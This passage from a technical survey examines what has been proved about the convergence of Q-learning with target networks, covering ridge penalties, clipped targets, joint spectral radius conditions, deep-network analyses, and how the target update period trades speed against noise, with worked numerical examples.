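The argument also explains why a penalty works on the two-state, two-action example, which has one feature and Σ = 6.25. The penalty multiplies the reward and the discount by 6.25/(6.25 + η). The weight stops diverging once the effective discount falls below 5/6, which at γ = 0.9 requires η above 0.5. With η = 1, the effective discount is 0.776 and the weight settles at 12.5.

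But the equivalence is exact only when Σ is a multiple of the identity. In general, the penalty multiplies the regression solution by λ/(λ + η) along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, so it acts mainly on directions that the data barely determine. In the example with the nearly dependent features (1, δ) and (1, −δ), each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplied the second weight by −1.8 at δ = 0.1. A penalty of η = 0.01 changes this factor to −0.9, so the weight converges, while the first weight's regression solution shrinks by only 1%. Getting the same stability by lowering the discount factor would have required reducing it from 0.9 to 0.45 everywhere.

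The unregularised solution can also be a poor approximation of the true values. Zhang and colleagues computed the regularised and unregularised solutions on a two-state problem that Zico Kolter published in 2011. The features can nearly represent the true values, yet the unregularised solution's error becomes arbitrarily large when about 71% of the data come from one state. A penalty of 0.01 did not remove this spike in the error, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 did.

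The theorem's conditions support the critics, though. The result for policy evaluation requires the norm of the feature matrix to be below about 2√η/γ. In a table of 100 equally frequent pairs at γ = 0.99, this forces the effective discount below 0.04, and rescaling the features does not help. Much of this restriction arises because the proof rounds a factor of 1/√N up to 1. Restoring the factor allows an effective discount as high as 0.80. Even so, a table needs no penalty, so Chen and colleagues are right that the guarantee has a drawback in the simplest case. Their broader claim that a penalty amounts to a smaller discount factor does not hold when Σ has very unequal eigenvalues.

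### Clipping the targets

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves the discount factor unchanged. They clip each of the target network's estimates to between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ) before using it in a target. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no true value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). DQN instead clips the whole error between target and prediction. Their algorithm also resets the online weights to zero after every copy to the target network, whereas DQN continues from the current weights.

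Clipping changes the two-state, two-action example as follows. The largest reward there is 4, so at γ = 0.9 the clipping level is 40. Once the weight is above 10, the estimate 4θ is clipped to 40 and stops feeding the growth. Fitting the backed-up values then gives

θ ← 9.64 + 0.216θ

and the weight converges to about 12.3, close to the result with a ridge penalty of 1. The clipped estimates are 12.3, 24.6, 24.6 and 40, against true values of 35.2, 38, 36.2 and 40. The values are still inaccurate, but the greedy policy is optimal.

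Theorem 3.1 bounds the error of the clipped estimates after T target periods of K updates each. The features must be linearly independent, with the absolute values in each feature vector adding up to at most 1. A fixed policy collects the data, as one continuing trajectory, and must try every action and keep reaching every state. Writing λmin for the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the expected largest error is at most the sum of:

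- γᵀ times the initial error, which is what remains from unfinished Bellman backups;
- 2(1 − λmin α)^((K − t − 1)/2) / (√λmin (1 − γ)²), from unfinished regressions;
- 24√(α(t + 1)) / (λmin (1 − γ)²), from sampling noise;
- ε/(1 − γ), from the limits of the features.

Here t is the mixing time, the number of steps before the state distribution is within α of its long-run average, and ε is the largest error in fitting one backup with the features.

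The proof tracks the error from one copy of the target network to the next. A Bellman backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the imperfect fit then adds at most ε plus the regression error. Later backups discount these additions, and summing them gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). Clipping bounds the fitting error, which could otherwise grow without limit along with the estimates.

The paper defines ε as a worst case over functions that the features can represent, but the proof applies it to clipped estimates, which usually fall outside that class. In the example, no single number multiplied by 1, 2, 2 and 4 gives 12.3, 24.6, 24.6 and 40. Defining ε as the worst case over clipped estimates as well fixes the proof without changing the rest of it.

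Chen and colleagues find that the number of samples needed to bring the first three terms together within a desired accuracy grows roughly with the inverse square of that accuracy, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The last term is zero when the values are stored in a table or the features can represent every backup exactly. Otherwise it can be large. In the example it is 144, although no clipped estimate could be wrong by more than 80 and the largest actual error is about 23.

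Clipping guarantees that the modified equation has a solution, but Chen and colleagues do not know whether the solution is unique or whether the algorithm converges to it.

### The bound at the scale of DQN

The last hidden layer of DQN has 512 units, and γ = 0.99. Suppose a linear learner has 512 features. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared length of a feature vector, which is at most 1, so λmin is at most 1/512. The theorem requires

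α ≤ λmin(1 − γ)²/130 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹

This is generous, because the general result behind the theorem limits the product of α and the mixing time, not α alone.

At this step size the noise term is still about 6,700, even if the states mix in a single step. Clipped estimates lie between −100 and 100 and true values between 0 and 100, so no error can exceed 200. The noise term falls below 200 only if α is below 1.3 × 10⁻¹². With steps that small, the regression term takes many updates to shrink, and the shortest period that keeps the sum of the two terms below 200 is about 9 × 10¹⁵ updates, at α ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹². DQN copies its weights every 10,000 updates, so its period would have to be roughly a trillion times as long for the bound to rule out any possible error.

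These numbers come from worst-case constants and should not be read as recommendations. The required period grows with roughly the cube of the number of features. The regression is far quicker without sampling noise. At α = 0.1, 10,000 noise-free updates leave 14% of the distance to the regression solution in a direction with eigenvalue 1/512. The theorem shows that clipping and a target network suffice for a bounded error, but it cannot explain why DQN's settings work.

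### More features than data

*Target Networks and Over-Parameterization Stabilize Off-Policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner with more features than distinct state-action pairs in the data. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper shows that more updates per target stabilise learning and gives high-probability bounds on the estimation error, but it needs many assumptions about the features, transitions and data. Lee describes the result as mainly about estimating the value of a policy.

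With this many features, the regression can fit every frozen target exactly. If the data also include every next state-action pair, fitted Q-iteration converges for the same reason that it converges on the version of Baird's star with a full set of features. The two-feature example from the earlier sections has two states, so it is the boundary case. TD learning diverged there, but a target period of 10 was enough for convergence.

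Extra features do not help if a next state-action pair is missing from the data. Its estimate is then a combination of the fitted estimates, and the coefficients in that combination can be large. In the one-weight example, the next state's estimate is twice the fitted one, and adding a feature that only the next state has would not stop the divergence.

Wu and colleagues found an error in the part of the paper on TD learning without a target network, but they list no mistake in the target-network result. Proposition 3.1 requires the spectral radius of the update matrix for the weights to be below 1. With more weights than data pairs, some directions in weight space never change, so the matrix always has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and no problem meets the condition. The usual repair is to track the estimates instead of the weights, as in the calculation for Baird's star. After corresponding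 with Che and colleagues in October 2025, Wu and colleagues expected a correction.

### Unmodified updates and the joint spectral radius

Lee proved convergence for the hard and soft updates as practitioners use them, with the max and without clipping, projections or penalties. Lee assumes a constant step size below 2/λmax(Σ), linearly independent features, and data that cover every state-action pair. The theorems concern average updates, but Lee argues that standard methods for handling unbiased sampling noise extend them to random samples.

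The main step replaces the max with a choice between matrices. Suppose a state has two actions with estimates 5 and 8, and the solution assigns them 9 and 6. The maxima are 8 and 9, a difference of −1. The differences for the two actions are −4 and 2, which average to −1. The difference between two maxima always lies between the smallest and largest differences for individual actions, so some mixture of actions gives exactly that difference. The error therefore follows the fixed-policy formula exactly, but the policy can change each time the weights are copied to the target network.

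The joint spectral radius, the measure of worst-case growth mentioned earlier, is the limit, as k grows, of the k-th root of the largest norm among products of k matrices. The matrices in each product come from a given family, with repeats allowed. For a single matrix, it equals the ordinary spectral radius. For the earlier pair of matrices that cause growth only when they alternate, it is 2.

If the joint spectral radius is below 1, there is a norm in which every matrix in the family shrinks every error by at least some common factor. Mixtures of the matrices then shrink errors too, so the update is a contraction. Learning therefore converges geometrically from every starting point to a unique fixed point, which solves the projected Bellman equation exactly, with no bias from a penalty or clipping.

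Theorem 6.1 compares the joint spectral radius of fitted Q-iteration, ρ_F, with that of plain Q-learning, ρ_Q:

| ρ_F | ρ_Q | Target period of 1 | All sufficiently long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | below 1 | converges | converge |
| below 1 | above 1 | no guarantee | converge |
| above 1 | below 1 | converges | no guarantee |
| above 1 | above 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The result for long periods follows because the family of matrices for period m approaches that of fitted Q-iteration as m grows, and the joint spectral radius changes continuously with the matrices. This argument does not show how long the period must be for the guarantee to apply. The theorem also addresses "small" periods, but the proof covers only m = 1, not even m = 2.

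The two-state, two-action example has one weight, so its joint spectral radius is the largest of the four policies' factors in absolute value. At γ = 0.9 the factors for fitted Q-iteration are 0.54, 0.65, 0.97 and 1.08. The largest factor reaches 1 at γ = 5/6, the same value at which the solution disappears. At γ = 0.8 the largest factor is 0.96, so the theorem guarantees convergence whenever the target update period is long enough.

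A value above 1 does not prove divergence, because the learner may never select the harmful sequence of policies. To see this, turn the rewards in the example into costs of the same size, −1, −2, −2 and −4, and keep γ = 0.9. The matrices do not depend on the rewards, so the joint spectral radius is still 1.08. Fitted Q-iteration now follows

θ ← −1 + 1.08θ if θ is positive, and θ ← −1 + 0.54θ if it is negative

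From any start below 12.5, the weight falls below zero and converges to about −2.17, where the greedy policy is optimal. Only starts above 12.5 diverge. The same holds for every target period when α is at most 0.16. With a single fixed policy, no switch can occur, and a spectral radius above 1 does imply divergence from almost every start.

Checking the condition is difficult in practice. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, each with its own matrix. Building these matrices requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning is meant to work without. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why target networks can work than for choosing a target period.

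Lee's result for soft updates with small τ, described earlier, requires ρ_F to be below 1. If ρ_Q is below 1, learning is also stable for τ close to 1, provided the target moves after the online network. If the target moves first, stable Q-learning does not guarantee that the combined system is stable.

### Linear Q-learning without a target network

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) applies the same tool to Q-learning with one set of weights. If ρ_Q is below 1, the average update converges geometrically to the unique solution of the projected Bellman equation. Lee and Lim treat each update from independent random samples as this average update plus noise and derive a finite-time error bound.

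They also give two small examples in which Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration behave in opposite ways. In one, a state with feature 1 supplies 99% of the data and leads to a state with feature −10, which leads to itself. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, Q-learning reaches the correct weight in a single averaged update, while fitted Q-iteration multiplies the error by about −4 each round. The formula for Eₘ gives factors of −0.80 for a target period of 2 and −1.44 for a period of 3, so training converges with two updates per target but diverges with three.

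The other example is weaker evidence. It has a single state with feature 10, and Q-learning diverges when the step size α is 0.5 but converges for any α below 0.2.

The older condition of Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro is much harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues add a factor of 2 that they say is missing from its original statement. They show that with as many features as state-action pairs, the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/√(2A), where A is the number of actions. For 18 actions, the most in an Atari game, that limit is about 0.17. A table is an example of this case, and Q-learning with a table converges at any γ below 1, so the condition is far from necessary for convergence.

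The boundedness theorem of Liu, Xie and Zhang depends on the agent's own behaviour instead. That behaviour matters in the two-state, two-action example, which diverges at γ = 0.9 when a fixed policy picks both actions equally often. Suppose the agent instead takes its greedy action 90% of the time. While the weight is positive, most of the data then come from the second state, where the agent keeps choosing the second action and the feature stays at 4. Each round of fitted Q-iteration now multiplies the error by 0.92 instead of 1.08, and plain Q-learning with a small step size converges to a weight of about 13.2. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.02, so taking the greedy action 90% of the time is no longer enough. Liu, Xie and Zhang's theorem uses a different exploration rule and guarantees only boundedness. Lee and Lim prove convergence, but under a condition that many problems don't meet.

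### The results side by side

| Result | Learning rule | Main conditions | What the weights or values do | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and He (2019) | TD learning with soft, double or periodic targets | Fixed policy | Weights converge | Finite-sample bound for periodic targets |
| Carvalho and colleagues (2020) | Target weights track Σθ | Short feature vectors, fixed data-collecting policy | Converge to the solution of an altered equation | None |
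| Zhang and colleagues | Soft target, two projections, ridge penalty | Small features, shrinking step sizes, target slower than online network | Converge to a regularised solution | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Hard target with clipped estimates | Fixed exploring policy, very small α, long period | Error stays bounded; convergence unproved | About 1/accuracy² samples, up to the features' error |
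| Che and colleagues (2024) | Hard target, more features than data pairs | Many structural assumptions, mainly for estimating a policy's value | Estimation error stays bounded with high probability | High-probability error bound |
| Lee | Unmodified hard and soft targets with the max | Joint spectral radius below 1, α below 2/λmax(Σ), average updates | Converge to the exact projected solution | Geometric |
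| Lee and Lim | Q-learning without a target network | Joint spectral radius below 1 | Average update converges to the exact projected solution | Geometric, with a finite-time bound for independent samples |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Q-learning without a target network | Agent acts on its own estimates, with scaled exploration | Weights reach a bounded set and may not settle | Rate for reaching the set |

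## What has been proved when the value function is a neural network?

Convergence theorems need stronger assumptions for neural networks than for linear value functions. A linear learner's features stay fixed, but a network's features change as it trains, and its regression problems can have many solutions or poor local minima. No theorem can guarantee convergence in every case, because Wang and Ueda (2021) showed in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* that DQN can diverge and stop working in realistic settings.

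### Fitted Q-iteration with a deep network

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replace the replay memory with n fresh, independent samples per round from a fixed distribution. They also assume that every round finds the network that best fits its frozen targets, so their analysis does not address the difficulty of training. These simplifications turn DQN into fitted Q-iteration with K rounds, one for each copy of the target network.

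Their Theorem 4.4 bounds how much value the final greedy policy loses on average compared with the optimal policy. Suppose the input has r dimensions, and the rewards and transition probabilities have smoothness β, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The bound is then

loss ≤ c φ |A| (log n)ᵖ n^(−β/(2β + r)) / (1 − γ)² + 4γ^(K+1) R / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, φ measures how well the data cover the problem, and c and p are constants. The first term is the statistical error, which depends on the number of samples and does not shrink with more rounds. The second is the iteration error, which each round multiplies by γ.

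With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy's value can be more than 200 below the optimum. The iteration term starts near 40,000 and falls below 200 only after 527 rounds, or 5.3 million updates at DQN's period of 10,000 updates per round. The statistical error term is the largest regression error of any round multiplied by up to 2φγ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 when φ = 1. The bound would therefore permit a loss of 198 even if the regression error were only 0.01 per round.

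Because of this exponent, the amount of data needed grows rapidly with the size of the input. With β = 2 and r = 4, the statistical error falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. DQN's input is four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 numbers, and at the same β the factor of 16 would become a number with more than 4,000 digits. Fan and colleagues get a usable rate by assuming that the backed-up values are built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

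The coverage constant φ can be large too. It is 1,000 in a deterministic environment with a million state-action pairs, one starting pair and data spread equally over all pairs. It is infinite if some policy can reach a pair that is missing from the data.

The theorem also requires that the network class can closely approximate the Bellman backup of any network in it. The one-weight example violates both conditions, because its data omit the second state and its single weight cannot represent the backed-up values. The assumptions therefore exclude the cases in which fitted Q-iteration diverges.

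In this proof, the target network only keeps the targets fixed while each regression runs to completion. The theorem describes the limit of a very long target period. It does not show whether 10,000 updates are enough, and it does not compare DQN with and without a target network.

Fan and colleagues argue separately that the target network is necessary. If the target uses the online weights, the expected squared error between prediction and target equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and both depend on θ. The earlier action earns 1 and then either ends the game or leads to a state with estimated value v, with equal probability. At γ = 0.9 its target is 1 or 1 + 0.9v, with variance 0.2025v². Minimising the total error would push v towards zero just to make the target less random.

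This is a good reason not to minimise that error directly, but Q-learning already avoids doing so. The semi-gradient treats the target as a constant, so the random part of the target averages out and its variance does not affect the expected update to v. The argument therefore does not show that ordinary Q-learning needs a target network.

### Dependent data and continuous time

Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, replace the requirement of independent samples with the assumption that dependence between samples in a minibatch decays exponentially with the distance between them. The statistical error then shrinks more slowly as the number of samples grows, with the exponent falling from β/(2β + r) to β/(2β + 2r), where r can now be the dimension of a simpler structure inside the input. With β = 2 and r = 4, halving the error takes 64 times as many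 samples instead of 16.

Their theorem still assumes a fixed policy for collecting data and an exact fit in every round. It also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action. This fails when some actions have random outcomes and others do not. The target network again appears only as the frozen function in the regression, and the proof gets from one round to the next using Fan and colleagues' error-propagation result.

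For continuous-time problems, Qi (2026), in *Viscosity Convergence Analysis for Deep Q-Networks*, proves convergence for a network whose layers average nearby values with non-negative weights. This averaging makes the update monotone, meaning that raising the input values never lowers the output. Monotonicity, stability and an assumed consistency with the underlying equation are together enough for repeated updates to converge. The proof does not use a target network. Qi distinguishes this idealised iteration from practical training, where fitting a network at each step adds an approximation error.

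The same holds for two related papers. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (Qi, 2025) adapts classical stochastic approximation theorems to a continuous-time form of Q-learning. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) studies the Bellman targets and describes its result as operator-level theory "rather than a convergence theorem for practical sampled DQN training".

### A finite number of gradient steps

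Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, analyse the gradient steps instead of assuming an exact fit. Their version of DQN takes a fixed number of gradient steps with momentum towards frozen targets, copies the weights and repeats. They prove that the weights get within some error of W∗, a set of weights that represents Q∗ exactly, and that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

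Each copy multiplies the distance to W∗ by at most γ + c(1 − γ), where c is a small constant that grows with ε, the probability of a random action. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1 this factor is 0.991, so the distance halves within 77 copies, compared with 69 for exact Bellman backups. A higher ε slows learning but allows the network to start further from W∗.

The frozen target helps here because it gives the gradient steps a fixed regression problem within each period. The theorem needs strong assumptions, however. Minibatches must be independent, and training must start near W∗, though there is no particular reason to expect a random initial network to be there. Some setting of the weights must also represent Q∗ exactly, an assumption that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out in discussing the result.

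### A condition on the step size and target period

Fellows and colleagues don't assume exact fits or a network that can represent the true values, but they evaluate a fixed policy, so their theorems omit the max. They handle nonlinearity through Jacobians, the matrices that describe how an update responds to small changes in the weights. A network's Jacobian changes with the weights, so they average it along the straight line from the current weights to a solution. Multiplying the weight error by this average gives the exact update. The formulas from the linear case then hold with these averages in place of Σ and γC.

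In the linear case, the error map for a target period of k updates can be written as

Eₖ = (I − αΣ)ᵏ⁻¹E₁ + [I − (I − αΣ)ᵏ⁻¹]F

This mixes one TD update, E₁, with a full fitted update, F. Let J_TD and J_FPE be the largest factors by which these two updates can stretch an error. (FPE stands for fitted policy evaluation, which is fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy.) Let λ be the curvature of the regression loss in the direction that converges most slowly, and let ρ = |1 − αλ|ᵏ⁻¹. Bounding each part separately gives the condition function of Fellows and colleagues:

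𝒞(α, k) = ρ J_TD + (1 + ρ) J_FPE

Under their Theorem 3, each copy of the weights to the target network multiplies the expected weight error by at most 𝒞(α, k) and then adds a noise term. If 𝒞(α, k) is below 1, the error shrinks geometrically until the noise dominates.

As k grows, ρ goes to zero and 𝒞 falls towards J_FPE. The inequality in the paper's monotonicity property is reversed. As printed, it implies that 𝒞 rises with k, but the argument works only if 𝒞 falls.

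The printed noise term also has one factor of α too many. At k = 1, an update that starts at the solution moves the weights by α times the noise, but the printed term allows only α² times the noise. The error still settles at a level set by the noise, but that level is higher than the printed formula gives.

Theorem 4 shows which periods are long enough. If J_FPE is below 1 and α is below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax bound the curvature, then 𝒞(α, k) is below 1 whenever

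k > 1 + log[(1 − J_FPE)/(J_TD + J_FPE)] / log(1 − αλmin)

Fellows and colleagues illustrate their condition with J_FPE = 0.85, J_TD = 1.5 and α = 0.1, which makes the fraction inside the logarithm 0.15/2.35, or about 0.064. If λmin = 1, each update multiplies the remaining regression error by 0.9, and the target period k must be at least 28. The minimum rises to 275 if λmin = 0.1 and 2,752 if λmin = 0.01. The required period grows roughly in proportion to 1/(αλmin), so the flattest direction of the loss determines how long the target must stay fixed.

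The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At k = 1 the algorithm is plain TD learning, whose true factor is at most J_TD. But 𝒞 is J_TD + 2J_FPE, which is 3.2 with these values. Even if TD learning shrank every error to 0.9 of its size, 𝒞 would be 2.6. The extra terms come from adding the sizes of two parts that partly cancel in Eₖ.

Because of the same looseness, Theorem 4 does not cover the example with features (1, 0) and (2, 1), even though a target network with a period of 10 is enough for convergence there. F can stretch some errors by a factor of 2.85 in a single round, so J_FPE is above 1 and the theorem's condition fails.

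### Can regularisation always make the condition hold?

Fellows and colleagues argue that a suitable penalty can always stabilise fitted updates. Their penalty pulls the online weights towards the target weights, whereas the ridge penalty pulls them towards zero. They combine it with a term that swaps the roles of the two networks. Neither addition changes plain TD learning or its solutions. They conclude from this that tuning α and k is enough for stability on any problem.

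The one-weight example, where Σ = 1 and γC = 1.8, is a counterexample. Let H be the regularised curvature and J the regularised effect of the target weight. The method leaves the TD update unchanged, so J − H is 0.8 whatever the penalty. A fitted update multiplies the error by J/H = 1 + 0.8/H, which is above 1 for every positive H.

A negative H can make J/H smaller than 1, but then the regression loss curves downwards, and gradient steps move the online weight away from the fitted solution. Theorem 4 excludes this case by requiring positive curvature. In this example, the penalty can satisfy either of the theorem's two main conditions, but not both. This agrees with the determinant test, which showed that no target period or soft update can stabilise learning there. Theorem 4 applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not remove the deadly triad in general.

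### Shrinking step sizes

Fellows and colleagues also prove that a fixed target period k brings no benefit in the limit if the step size α shrinks to zero. As in the linear case, k updates with a small α amount to one TD step of size kα, plus a correction of order α². This correction becomes negligible as α shrinks, so convergence depends only on the TD Jacobian. *Deep Q-Learning* (2020), an asymptotic analysis, also concludes that a target network does not change the convergence properties of deep Q-learning.

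This is consistent with the proofs for linear value functions in which the target's step size shrinks faster than the online step size, because a fixed update period never slows the target relative to the online weights. The practical remedy is to keep the step size constant, as most agents do, or to lengthen the period as the step size falls.

For nonlinear networks, the TD Jacobian can be unstable even with on-policy data, because it contains an extra term, the Bellman error multiplied by the second derivatives of the network. This term is zero for a linear value function, but for a network it can be large enough to reverse the sign required for stability, as in the outward spiral that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed.

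### Very wide networks without a target network

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, prove that TD learning with a sufficiently wide network converges without any target network. Their basic network has one hidden layer of m units:

Q(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵢ bᵢ max(0, Wᵢ·x)

The output signs bᵢ are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the input weights Wᵢ. After each update the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball of radius B around their starting values, and it finally returns the average of the weights. The error after T updates falls as 1/T with exact averages and as 1/√T with samples.

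The proof works because a wide network behaves almost like a linear value function. Each hidden unit's weight vector starts with a length of about 1, but the combined weights of all m units can move only a distance B, so a typical unit moves by at most B/√m. With B = 10 and a million units, that is 0.01. Few units therefore switch between active and inactive, and the gradients, which act as the features, hardly change. The convergence argument for on-policy linear TD learning then applies approximately.

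These results show that a target network is not always necessary for convergence. But they assume independent samples from the long-run distribution of the policy under evaluation, a setting where linear TD learning already converges. The result for Q-learning needs what Cai and colleagues call "stronger regularity conditions".

Width alone does not prevent divergence when the data are off-policy. Baird's star can be rebuilt with inputs of length 1. The central state has a 1 in the first position, and each of the six outer states has 0.6 in the first position and 0.8 in a position of its own. In an infinitely wide network of the type above, the gradient overlap of two inputs is their dot product times the fraction of hidden units active for both. This overlap is 0.5 for a state with itself, 0.211 between an outer state and the centre, and 0.111 between two outer states.

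If all six outer estimates have the same error, training moves the central estimate 1.2 times as far as the outer ones, which produces the same loop as in the linear star. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1, zero rewards and data spread equally over the seven states, the estimates double about every 270 updates while the weights stay near their starting values. The same average updates converge with a target period of about 80 updates or more. A target network can therefore stabilise learning in a wide network that would otherwise diverge.

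### How the assumptions compare with real training

Theorem 4 requires positive curvature in every direction, which is its hardest assumption to satisfy. The 2015 DQN has about 1.7 million weights and a replay memory of one million transitions. When a network fits its targets exactly, each transition adds curvature in at most one direction, so almost 700,000 directions have none.

Collecting more data would not solve this. In a network whose hidden units output max(0, z) for an input z, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. At a solution the loss is flat along this change, so its smallest curvature is zero. A penalty on the distance between online and target weights adds curvature but keeps all these equivalent solutions. The update therefore cannot shrink every weight error, because an update that does so can have only one solution.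 Analysing the estimates instead of the weights could avoid the problem, as the calculation for Baird's star did.

The theorems also assume simpler optimisers than the ones in use. For plain gradient steps with DQN's step size of 0.00025 and target period of 10,000, the illustrative values of Fellows and colleagues would require a smallest curvature of at least 1.1. But DQN used RMSProp, and many later agents use Adam. Both divide each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so a direction with small gradients can get a much larger step than the theorems allow for. This may finish the regression sooner. The optimiser also enters each new target period with averages computed from the old targets, which the momentum analysis of Zhang, Li and colleagues does not cover.

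DQN is also far from fitting its targets exactly. In one target period, it draws 10,000 minibatches of 32 transitions, or 320,000 samples, which is less than a third of one pass through its memory. The agent adds about 40,000 new transitions in that time, replacing only 4% of the memory. Treating the data as fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation within a period, but not over the 527 periods it takes for Fan and colleagues' iteration term to fall below 200, because the memory is replaced about 21 times.

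Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, accounts for such gaps one by one. The method learns the values of states and uses a predictive model to choose actions, in tasks that last at most H steps. The analysis splits the difference between the trained update and the ideal Bellman update into six errors, which come from:

- unfinished fitting
- reuse of the same transitions
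- the way the algorithm builds its targets
- the replay memory
- action selection
- exploration

Only errors from the last H − 1 target periods affect the final bound. The value of a state with h steps left depends only on states with h − 1 steps left, so correct values spread back one step per period and replace older errors. For training with a replay memory and ordinary gradient steps, the theorem proves convergence if all six errors shrink, but it does not prove that they do.

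Halgryn and colleagues tested the independence assumption on three small tasks (CartPole, FrozenLake and LunarLander). They estimated how strongly earlier samples predict later ones, along the trajectories of trained agents and within the minibatches used for training. Replay reduced the dependence but did not remove it. In CartPole, the dependence faded slowly along trajectories but fell roughly exponentially within minibatches.

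These measurements support the assumption of decaying dependence better than the assumption of independence. However, Halgryn and colleagues used their own sampler, which draws minibatches as contiguous blocks of experience. DQN normally draws transitions uniformly with replacement, which they consider problematic for their theory, so the results are only indirect evidence about standard DQN.

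## How slowly should the target be updated?

The theorems give few usable values for the target period, so practitioners tune it, and their settings differ by a factor of several hundred. DQN's period of 10,000 updates and DDPG's soft rate of τ = 0.001 are at the slow end. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a later relative of DDPG that adds a reward for acting randomly, usually uses τ = 0.005, as Pleiss and colleagues did for their SAC baseline in 2026. Their Atari baseline, a Double DQN agent, copied its weights every 30,000 steps, or 7,500 updates, since it trained once every four steps.

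Some recent agents update the target much more often. Tian, Celik and Neumann (2025), in *Chunking the Critic*, replaced SAC's critic with a Transformer that scores short sequences of actions. The resulting agent, T-SAC, solved most of 50 simulated robot-manipulation tasks within about 5 million steps. It computes every target from a stored copy of the critic, which it keeps for a fixed number of updates. This is a hard update, with m = 20 on the locomotion tasks, although the paper describes T-SAC as needing no target network.

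We can compare these settings by the average age of the target's weights, which is about m/2 updates for a hard update and 1/τ for a soft one.

| Agent | Setting | Average age, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | copy every 10,000 updates | 5,000 |
| Double DQN baseline (2026) | copy every 7,500 updates | 3,750 |
| DDPG (2015) | τ = 0.001 | 1,000 |
| SAC | τ = 0.005 | 200 |
| T-SAC (2025) | copy every 20 updates | 10 |

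T-SAC probably tolerates such a fresh target partly because it trains on returns of up to 16 steps, which depend less on the bootstrapped estimate.

### What a slow target costs

A table has no overlap between entries to correct, so without noise a frozen target only slows it down. Lee's rate for full-table updates, γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ per period, shows by how much at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1:

| Target period m | Error factor per period | Error factor per update | Updates to halve the error |
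|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 693 |
| 10 | 0.9935 | 0.99935 | 1,061 |
| 100 | 0.9900 | 0.99990 | 6,897 |
| 10,000 | 0.9900 | 0.999999 | 690,000 |

The updates between two copies can complete at most one full Bellman backup, which removes 1% of the error here. Ten updates get 65% of the way to that backup and 100 essentially complete it, so any more before the next copy are wasted.

The slowdown depends mainly on the product αm. With α = 0.001, a period of 100 reduces speed by only about 5%, because the regression has barely started when the target moves. The slowdown also depends on the size of the table. If the agent updates one of 52 equally frequent entries at a time, a period of 520 slows learning roughly as much as a period of 10 does above.

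Soft updates also slow learning, but soft and hard targets with the same average age do not learn at the same speed. When the target changes slowly, soft updates shrink the error by a factor of about 1 − τ(1 − γ) per update, and hard updates with period m shrink it by about 1 − (1 − γ)/m. The two are about equally fast when m = 1/τ, although the hard target is then only half as old on average. At the settings above, soft updates with τ = 0.005 halve the error in about 14,500 updates. Hard updates take 13,800 with a period of 200, and 27,500 with a period of 399, which gives the same average age as the soft target.

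### Why noise calls for longer periods

Real targets are noisy, and a longer period gives the learner time to average the noise away. Weissmann and colleagues analyse this trade-off for tabular Q-learning by treating it as two nested loops. Each pass of the outer loop is meant to perform one Bellman backup. The inner loop approximates that backup with m steps of stochastic gradient descent on frozen targets. If Eₙ is the largest error in the table after n copies and ηₙ is the expected error of the inner loop, then on average

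Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

The first term is the progress made by the backup, and the second is the error from doing it inexactly. If the step size falls during each period and resets at each copy, ηₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Lengthening the period makes each backup more accurate but allows fewer of them, and a short period leaves a permanent error from noise.

To see the size of the effect in a simplified version of the recursion, suppose the error starts at 10, each copy multiplies it by γ = 0.9 and then adds 10/√m, and the learner can make at most a million updates.

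| Target period | Copies | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 21,300 (the best fixed period) | 47 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.69 |
| growing from 1,100 to 69,000 | 60 | 0.57 |

The growing schedule needs fewer updates because later backups shrink the noise from earlier ones, but not the noise from the last period. Accuracy in the first few periods therefore matters little to the final estimate. A fixed period would need about 1.8 million updates to reach the same accuracy.

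Under the best schedule, one extra update would reduce the final error by the same amount in every period. Noise from period j, which has mⱼ updates, contributes γ^k/√mⱼ to the final error, where k is the number of later copies. An extra update in that period therefore reduces the final error in proportion to γ^k/mⱼ^1.5. Making this reduction equal across periods requires each period to be γ^(−2/3) times as long as the one before, or 7.3% longer at γ = 0.9.

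At γ = 0.99, the period grows by only 0.67% per copy and takes about 103 copies to double. The published algorithm of Weissmann and colleagues uses γ, but their theorem uses μ = (1 + γ)/2 instead, to allow for noise that grows with the current error. With μ, doubling takes about 207 copies.

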